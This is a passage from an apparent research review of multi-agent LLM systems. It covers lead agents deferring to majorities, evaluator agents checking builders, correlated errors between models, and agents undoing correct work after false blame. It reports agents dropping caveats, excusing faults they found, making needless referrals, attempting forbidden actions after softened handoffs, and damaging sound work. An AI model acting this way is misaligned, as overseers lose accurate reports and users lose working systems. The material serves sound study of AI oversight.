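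Removing every numerical score made chairs follow the majority only 3 points less often, so the direction of the comments was enough to influence them. When two specific reviews faced two generic ones, chairs also favoured the specific side more than they would have from the paper alone, whether or not that side agreed with ICLR. But a larger generic majority could outweigh this preference. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a generic majority 28% of the time at 2 to 1, 53% at 3 to 1 and 62% at 4 to 1.

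Following the generic majority can still be reasonable. In a pilot, two machine learning specialists compared the reviews of four papers. Both found the lone dissenter's points accurate more often than a generic reviewer's, but they mostly judged the majority's three reviews better grounded overall. Four papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and ICLR's real decisions aren't always right.

Smaller models can be swayed by a majority that gives no reasons. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer questions, then showed them answers from six simulated peers without any reasoning. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided, compared with 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. The effect was smaller when all six peers were correct, which raised the share of wrong answers that the models fixed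 from 32.7% to 51.5%. This is partly because the questions they had first got wrong were probably harder.

A majority is good evidence only if its members make their mistakes independently. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six models to identify unsafe content after reading messages from simulated peers. When the messages gave the wrong label, the models' average false-alarm rate was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the peers abstained. A majority vote raised the rate to 100%, because the same message had misled most of the panel.

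Agents don't always side with the majority, however. In *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026), a final agent received advice from three specialists on whether to comply with a request, refuse it or refer it to a higher authority. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to refer the request 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. Averaged over eight mostly small or older models, needless referrals rose from 3.8% with a single agent to 28.3% with specialists. Each specialist's job was to look for a particular reason not to comply, which probably encouraged referrals. But a final agent that favours the most cautious adviser isn't weighing the advice properly either.

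### Whether the second chair added anything

In the peer-review setting, the area chair writes a recommendation and the program chair makes the final decision, with access to the same paper, reviews and authors' reply. Under the plain prompt and adversarial reviews, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases (98.8%). Under the prompt with duties, the program chair was instructed to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, but still agreed in 891 of 939 cases (94.9%). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

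As with Seymour's 89% approval rate, these numbers don't show how the program chair made its decisions. It may have deferred to the area chair, or it may have read the same material and come to the same conclusion on its own, which is likely if both chairs run on the same model.

Another experiment makes independent agreement plausible. Xie and colleagues took 119 papers with a real 3-to-1 split among reviewers and ran the whole process twice for each model, moving the specific reviews from one side to the other. Under the plain prompt, the two final decisions matched in 691 of 711 pairs (97%), although neither run could access the other's result. When the prompt stated the duties, they matched in 90% of pairs. The comparison is loose because the papers were different and the reviews changed between runs. A direct test would reverse the area chair's recommendation and change nothing else,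 but the benchmark doesn't include one.

Whichever explanation is right, the program chairs offered little protection against the area chairs' errors. A program chair that always agrees with the area chair catches no errors, whether it thinks carefully or approves without reading. If ICLR's real decisions were correct, the program chairs were wrong 457 times under the plain prompt. Even if all 11 of their disagreements with the area chairs were corrections, the area chairs would have been wrong 468 times, and the program chairs would have caught 2.4% of those errors. The same calculation for the prompt with duties gives at most 48 of 308, or 16%.

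Giving reviewers more power to override can make decisions worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small open models review policy choices and made their recommendations final. Each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then allowed a change only if the reviewer showed that the proposal broke a required rule and that the replacement didn't. This restriction protected every correct proposal without reducing the number of violations the reviewers fixed properly. However, it also blocked improvements to acceptable proposals that weren't the best available. Without the restriction, one of the models had made such improvements successfully 87.5% of the time on a second set of tasks, which involved choosing between groups of public projects.

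### Limitations that disappear from the report

A witness might tell a committee that waiting times fell by a fifth, but that the figure is provisional and comes from 40 clinics. If the committee reports only that waiting times fell by a fifth, it presents a tentative result as a firm one.

Under the plain prompt, committee chairs dropped both limitations from 47% of the planted claims they cited. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures understate how often chairs dropped limitations, because they exclude claims that lost only one of the two.

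These rates also exclude claims that the report never mentions. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped both limitations about half as often as GLM-5.3-Flash, but it cited a third of the planted claims, compared with 58% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Multiplying the share of claims cited by the share of those that kept at least one limitation shows that about 22% of all planted claims reached the report with a limitation for Sol, 20% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 52% for Opus 5. Leaving out a claim is less misleading than overstating it, and no report can include everything, but the reader still doesn't learn what the witness found.

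RI-Bench has no human chairs for comparison. The closest evidence is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared models' summaries of medical articles with experts' summaries. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models. Those models are now old, but the comparison suggests that they didn't drop qualifications only because they had to shorten the text.

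Losing a limitation can be more serious when the next step depends on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied workflows in which a reviewer had correctly found that a missing approval or similar problem should stop an action. The researchers rewrote the finding in ways meant to imitate ordinary coordination, such as summarizing it or fitting it into an existing plan. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send a document it wasn't allowed to share.

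With one set of damaged handoffs, agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full description of the problem, including who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile, cut the rate to zero. Telling the agents to check for authorization cut it to 1.6% but left the handoffs just as damaged. Checking only the final action would have missed this damage, which could still mislead a later agent that wasn't told to check for authorization.

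### What stating the duties changed

| Result | Plain prompt | Prompt with duties |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a generic majority against ICLR's decision | 48% | 28% |
| Made the same decision from the paper alone | 31% | 34% |
| Agreed with a specific majority that supported ICLR's decision | 99% | 91% |
| Judge adopted the false fact | 3% | 3% |
| Judge named and rejected the false fact | 9% | 25% |
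| Committee chair cited a planted claim | 46% | 55% |
| Committee chair dropped both limitations from a cited claim | 47% | 33% |

Stating the duties had the largest effect on the models that had most often followed the majority. GLM-5.3's rate of following the majority fell from 71% to 33% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's from 66% to 27%, while Claude Opus 5's barely changed.

But part of this improvement may come from chairs trusting majorities less in general. In the control set, where the majority had specific arguments and agreed with ICLR, chairs followed it 8 percentage points less often. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the rate fell from 97–99% to 83–87%.

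Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often majorities are right. Suppose a share *m* of papers resembles the control set and the rest resemble the adversarial set. Stating the duties brings more decisions into line with ICLR's only if

20 × (1 − *m*) > 8 × *m*

which means *m* must be below about 71%. In the 119 papers with real votes, the majority matched ICLR's decision 78% of the time. At that rate, the duties would slightly reduce agreement with ICLR, by about 2 points. This is only a rough guide, since real majorities aren't always specific when they're right and generic when they're wrong.

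Anthropic found the same tension between its scout experiment and its hidden-profile tasks, because an agent that becomes more sceptical may catch the lying scout but may also dismiss the one group member who has the decisive fact. Anthropic suggests conditional trust as a remedy, similar to how courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

The results for the committee chairs are more encouraging, with fewer claims losing both limitations when the prompt stated the duties. Part of the improvement could have come from citing different claims, so Xie and colleagues looked separately at 723 claims that a model cited under both prompts. The share of these that lost both limitations still fell, from 46% under the plain prompt to 33% with the duties stated. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did no better overall with the duties stated, though Opus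 5 already had the lowest rate under the plain prompt.

A general instruction to be accurate may not work as well as a specific one. When Peters and Chin-Yee told older models to avoid inaccuracies, most of them generalized more, and DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralization rose from 26% to 67%. The committee chair's duties included distinguishing uncertainty from established findings, which addresses overgeneralization much more directly.

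### Whether more capable models do better

Xie and colleagues average the three success rates into a single RI score. Under the plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.86, and it also ranked first of the eight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. But GLM-5.3 ranked third on the index and last on RI, with 0.55, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked sixth on the index and third on RI.

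Capability may still matter, since the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, and about 0.8 without GLM-5.3, although eight models are too few to establish a general relationship. A developer choosing a lead could start with general capability, but GLM-5.3 shows why candidates also need to be tested in the lead role.

The effect of stating the duties also depends on the harness. On a set of especially difficult cases, stating them raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's RI score by 0.26 in one harness and by 0.02 in another. Repeating GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the same harness changed its score by about 0.1, so small differences between models mean little.

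### Disputed labels and silent subordinates

Peer-review decisions are either accept or reject, but deciding whether a court ruling adopted an error or a report kept a limitation takes judgement. Xie and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to make these judgements and had three people label a sample. The share of cited claims in the sample that had lost both limitations was 14% by one person's labels and 85% by another's. The majority label and Gemini both gave 47%, but the labellers disagreed so widely that the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating the absolute rate. By one person's labels, stating the duties had almost no effect in either setting. In the court cases, the majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 sampled rulings that Gemini had labelled as adopting the error, so the true rate of adoption may be below 2.9%.

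The chairs also couldn't ask their subordinates anything. When a review is vague, a lead agent whose workers are still running can usually ask the reviewer which experiment was weak and why. Asking might prevent some of these failures, though the leads in *Lost in Delegation* asked again about as often when an answer was right as when it was wrong.

Xie and colleagues also didn't give the same material to an agent outside a hierarchy, so the problem may not be specific to managing other agents. A model that drops limitations as a committee chair might drop them just as often when summarizing the same evidence for a user.

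## Separate checking agents: when an evaluator catches what the builder missed

The senior agents in RI-Bench could check a report only by reading it, while an agent that checks software can also run it. Cursor removed its integrator because one checker couldn't keep up with hundreds of workers, but a much smaller system at Anthropic has an evaluator agent that tests each application by using it.

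Rajasekaran (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* that agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem is worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a builder critical of its own work.

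### From one sentence to a tested application

The system has a planner, a builder and an evaluator, all of which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in the first version. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built afterwards.

The builder works on one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. For one feature, the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

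The builder then writes the code, reviews it and hands it over. The evaluator uses Playwright to open the application in a browser and click through it as a user would. It scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and if any score falls below its minimum, the feature fails. The builder gets a detailed list of faults to repair.

Because the criteria are specific, the complaints are too:

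| Agreed criterion | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the chosen tile | Tiles appear only where the drag starts and ends |
| The user can delete a character's starting point | The delete key needs two things selected, but a click selects only one |
| Animation frames can be reordered through the programming interface | The server treats the word "reorder" as a frame number and returns an error |

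Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two other Anthropic employees, said in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the third fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

### A $9 game maker and a $200 one

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full system:

| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
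|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with rough physics and a wall too high to jump |

The full system cost 22 times as much, but the single agent's program failed at its main purpose.

This compares only one run of each setup, and the evaluator wasn't the only difference. The planner had turned the request into 16 features, and the builder had far more time and money. A single agent with $200 and an instruction to play its own game might have noticed that the controls did nothing. The list of faults is better evidence for the evaluator, because the builder had already reviewed its work and handed it over with those faults.

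### An evaluator that found faults and approved them

The evaluator didn't work well at first. Rajasekaran writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent" (quality assurance). In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't a big deal and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it often missed subtler bugs.

To make the evaluator stricter, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements a person would disagree with, and rewrote its instructions to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

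An evaluator has to notice a fault and then reject the work. If it notices 80% of faulty pieces but excuses half of those, it rejects only 40% of faulty pieces. You can tell from its logs, but not from a list of its verdicts, whether it needs better tests or a firmer standard.

An evaluator can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models checking work against a list of requirements erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement and by adding requirements that weren't on the list. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding but more permissive about research. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the tuned evaluator rejected sound work.

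The evaluator's criteria also affect what the builder makes. In a related web design experiment, both agents' criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", which made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

### What checking costs

Rajasekaran later simplified the system for Claude Opus 4.6. The builder now worked for over two hours without dividing the job into features, and the evaluator tested the whole application afterwards. A music-production program took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

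| Phase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planning | $0.46 |
| First build | $71.08 |
| Two rounds of further building | $42.77 |
| Three evaluations | $10.39 |

The evaluations accounted for only 8% of the cost, but the building work after the first two accounted for another 34%. The first evaluation found that the program looked impressive but users couldn't move clips along the timeline. The second found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

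Claude couldn't hear the music. The evaluator could confirm that the controls worked, but listeners thought the music was poor, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the builder can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could handle some tasks alone that had needed checking with Opus 4.5, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those. Both models are now old, and today's models can probably handle more tasks without an evaluator.

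### Why the same model can miss the same faults

Suppose 20% of the work is faulty. If a checker misses 25% of the faults, 5% of all the work gets through with errors (20% × 25%). If the checker shares the builder's misunderstandings and misses 70% of the faults, that rises to 14%. The second checker may be just as careful as the first, but it finds the same mistakes plausible as the builder does, which seems to have happened with the two agents in Anthropic's shop.

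Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. In the example, if neither checker rejects any sound work, the first accepts 85 of the 100 pieces, and 80 of those 85 (94%) are sound, a gain of 14 points. The second accepts 94 pieces, of which 80 (85%) are sound, a gain of 5 points.

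Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One possible reason is that newer models already check themselves as they work. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

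A model may also be lenient because the work appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and rate its correctness. They measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a fresh context, 0.92 later in the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same response as the code. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't cause the bias by itself.

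Giving an evaluator its own context removes the leniency a builder shows toward its own work, which is a good reason to do it even if both run on the same model. But it removes only the leniency. If the model misunderstood a requirement while building, it will probably misunderstand it again while evaluating.

### How different other models are

An evaluator that runs on another company's model can still miss the builder's mistakes, because different models share many of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

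Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. This affects checking because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Even different kinds of models can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized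 grading model.

A second model can find errors the first one misses. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, though, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing itself. Song couldn't verify the same-model results because the records didn't include the model's raw output. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

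### When all nine workers agree

A lead with limited time might check only the questions on which its workers disagree. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates when this fails. In the example, nine workers answer the same yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each worker independently has a 20% chance of error. In the other 10%, they all rely on the same bad evidence, and each has a 90% chance of error.

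Of 1,000 questions, 900 are ordinary and 100 have bad evidence. On the ordinary questions, all nine workers are right about 121 times (900 × 0.8⁹) and almost never all wrong. On the questions with bad evidence, all nine are wrong about 39 times (100 × 0.9⁹). The lead therefore receives about 160 unanimous answers, of which 24% are wrong. If the workers never shared bad evidence, fewer than one unanimous answer in 100,000 would be wrong.

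The best use of a checker depends on how misleading the bad evidence is. Here the checker is wrong 2% of the time and examines about a quarter of the cases:

| Cases the checker examines | Final errors if bad evidence misleads each worker 80% of the time | Final errors if it misleads each worker 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| A random selection | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| The closest votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
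| Those where a check is expected to help most | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Checking close votes is the best policy at 80%, but at 90% it is worse than checking at random, and the best policy is to check the unanimous votes first.

The checker also needs different evidence than the workers have. If the bad evidence that misleads the workers always misleads the checker too, checking every case in the 80% version leaves 11.8% of the answers wrong, slightly more than not checking.

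These are calculations about hypothetical workers, and a real lead wouldn't know the error rates. A developer could estimate them by sampling cases with known answers, including some where the workers agreed. Recording each worker's sources would also help, since nine reports based on one web page are little better than one.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

Another way to avoid shared mistakes is to use ordinary software for part of the check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) does this for autoformalization, in which AI translates mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the one in the textbook.

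Mei and Douglas combined model judges with two mechanical checks. The numerical check substitutes numbers into a formula to see whether it holds. The vacuity check looks for statements that are empty or true for trivial reasons. The table shows the results for 471 statements about special functions, 289 of them incorrect, with the detection rates calculated from the published counts:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Incorrect share of accepted statements |
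|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges with mechanical checks | 98% | 45% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 90% | 18% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 75% | 12% | 31.0% |
| LeanScorer, in which a model judges each part of a statement | 97% | 54% | 10.8% |

The combined method does worse than GPT-5.5 on one measure, with a gap of 53 points between its two rates compared with 73 for GPT-5.5. But an incorrect statement in a mathematical library can mislead everyone who builds on it, so many false alarms may be acceptable if the method misses fewer errors. LeanScorer raised more false alarms than the combined method and still missed more errors, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the combined method misses fewer.

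Every model judge missed an error in a list of points where a certain function equals zero. The textbook orders the points by distance from the origin, but the Lean version ordered them by only one of their two coordinates. No such list can exist, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them. When the vacuity check replaced the conclusion with an arbitrary one, the proof still worked.

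In another case, the translation was accurate but the original statement was false. It implied that some constant *C* satisfies |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|² for every small number *z*. But *C* must be at least 10 at *z* = 0.1 and at least 100 at *z* = 0.01, and the required *C* keeps growing as *z* shrinks, so no constant works. The numerical check caught the error after all the model-based methods had accepted the statement.

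The numerical check is mechanical, but it can't evaluate every statement, and it may not sample the point where a formula fails. Most work also has requirements that no program can test, such as a game being fun. Anthropic's evaluator falls between mechanical checks and pure judgment. The delete key's failure to do anything is a fact, but a model still has to choose to test the key and judge that the failure matters.

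### When the builder "fixes" correct work

A false alarm does more harm if the builder believes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was already correct. The agent had either inherited the work with records supporting it or just completed it. It then received a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The agent couldn't check the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

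In one task, a manager blames an error on a website's security certificate setting. No replacement certificate is available, and removing the setting would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but still deleted the setting.

The researchers measured the damage by testing whether things that depended on the work still functioned. In Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work was:

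| Model | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% |

These are five of the 14 models tested, including those with the lowest and highest rates. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change. Stronger models more often found and cited the evidence that the work was correct, then damaged it anyway. Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of its runs, more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Recent checking didn't protect the work much, because agents were less likely to defend something they had just built and verified than work they had inherited.

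False alarms can cancel out much of an evaluator's benefit. If the builder repairs every genuine fault that the evaluator reports, then

faulty share after checking = *p* × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *H*

Here *p*, *D* and *F* are the share of faulty work, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, as before, and *H* is the chance that the builder breaks sound work after a false alarm. If *H* is 48%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator that misses a quarter of the faults leaves 8.8% of the work faulty, instead of 5%, when its false-alarm rate is 10%. At a rate of 40%, it leaves 20.4% faulty, slightly more than with no evaluator.

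In practice *H* should usually be lower, because Mao and colleagues deliberately chose claims that the agent couldn't check, whereas a builder told that the delete key is broken can press it to find out. But the problem also occurs in ordinary discussion between agents, and ChatEval's agents abandoned correct maths answers this way. Fu and colleagues found that the same design raised accuracy from 63% to 85% on a test of following explicit instructions, perhaps because agents can compare an answer with an instruction more easily than settle a dispute about arithmetic.

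Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. Without them, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A rule requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut this to 13.2%. A harness control cut it to 11.9% by blocking such changes until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed them. The rate fell to 10.8% when the control activated only if the agent seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

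All the accusations were false, so the experiment doesn't show how many necessary repairs these remedies would delay. An evaluator can reduce the risk of delay by including steps to reproduce each fault, so the builder has evidence that a change is justified.
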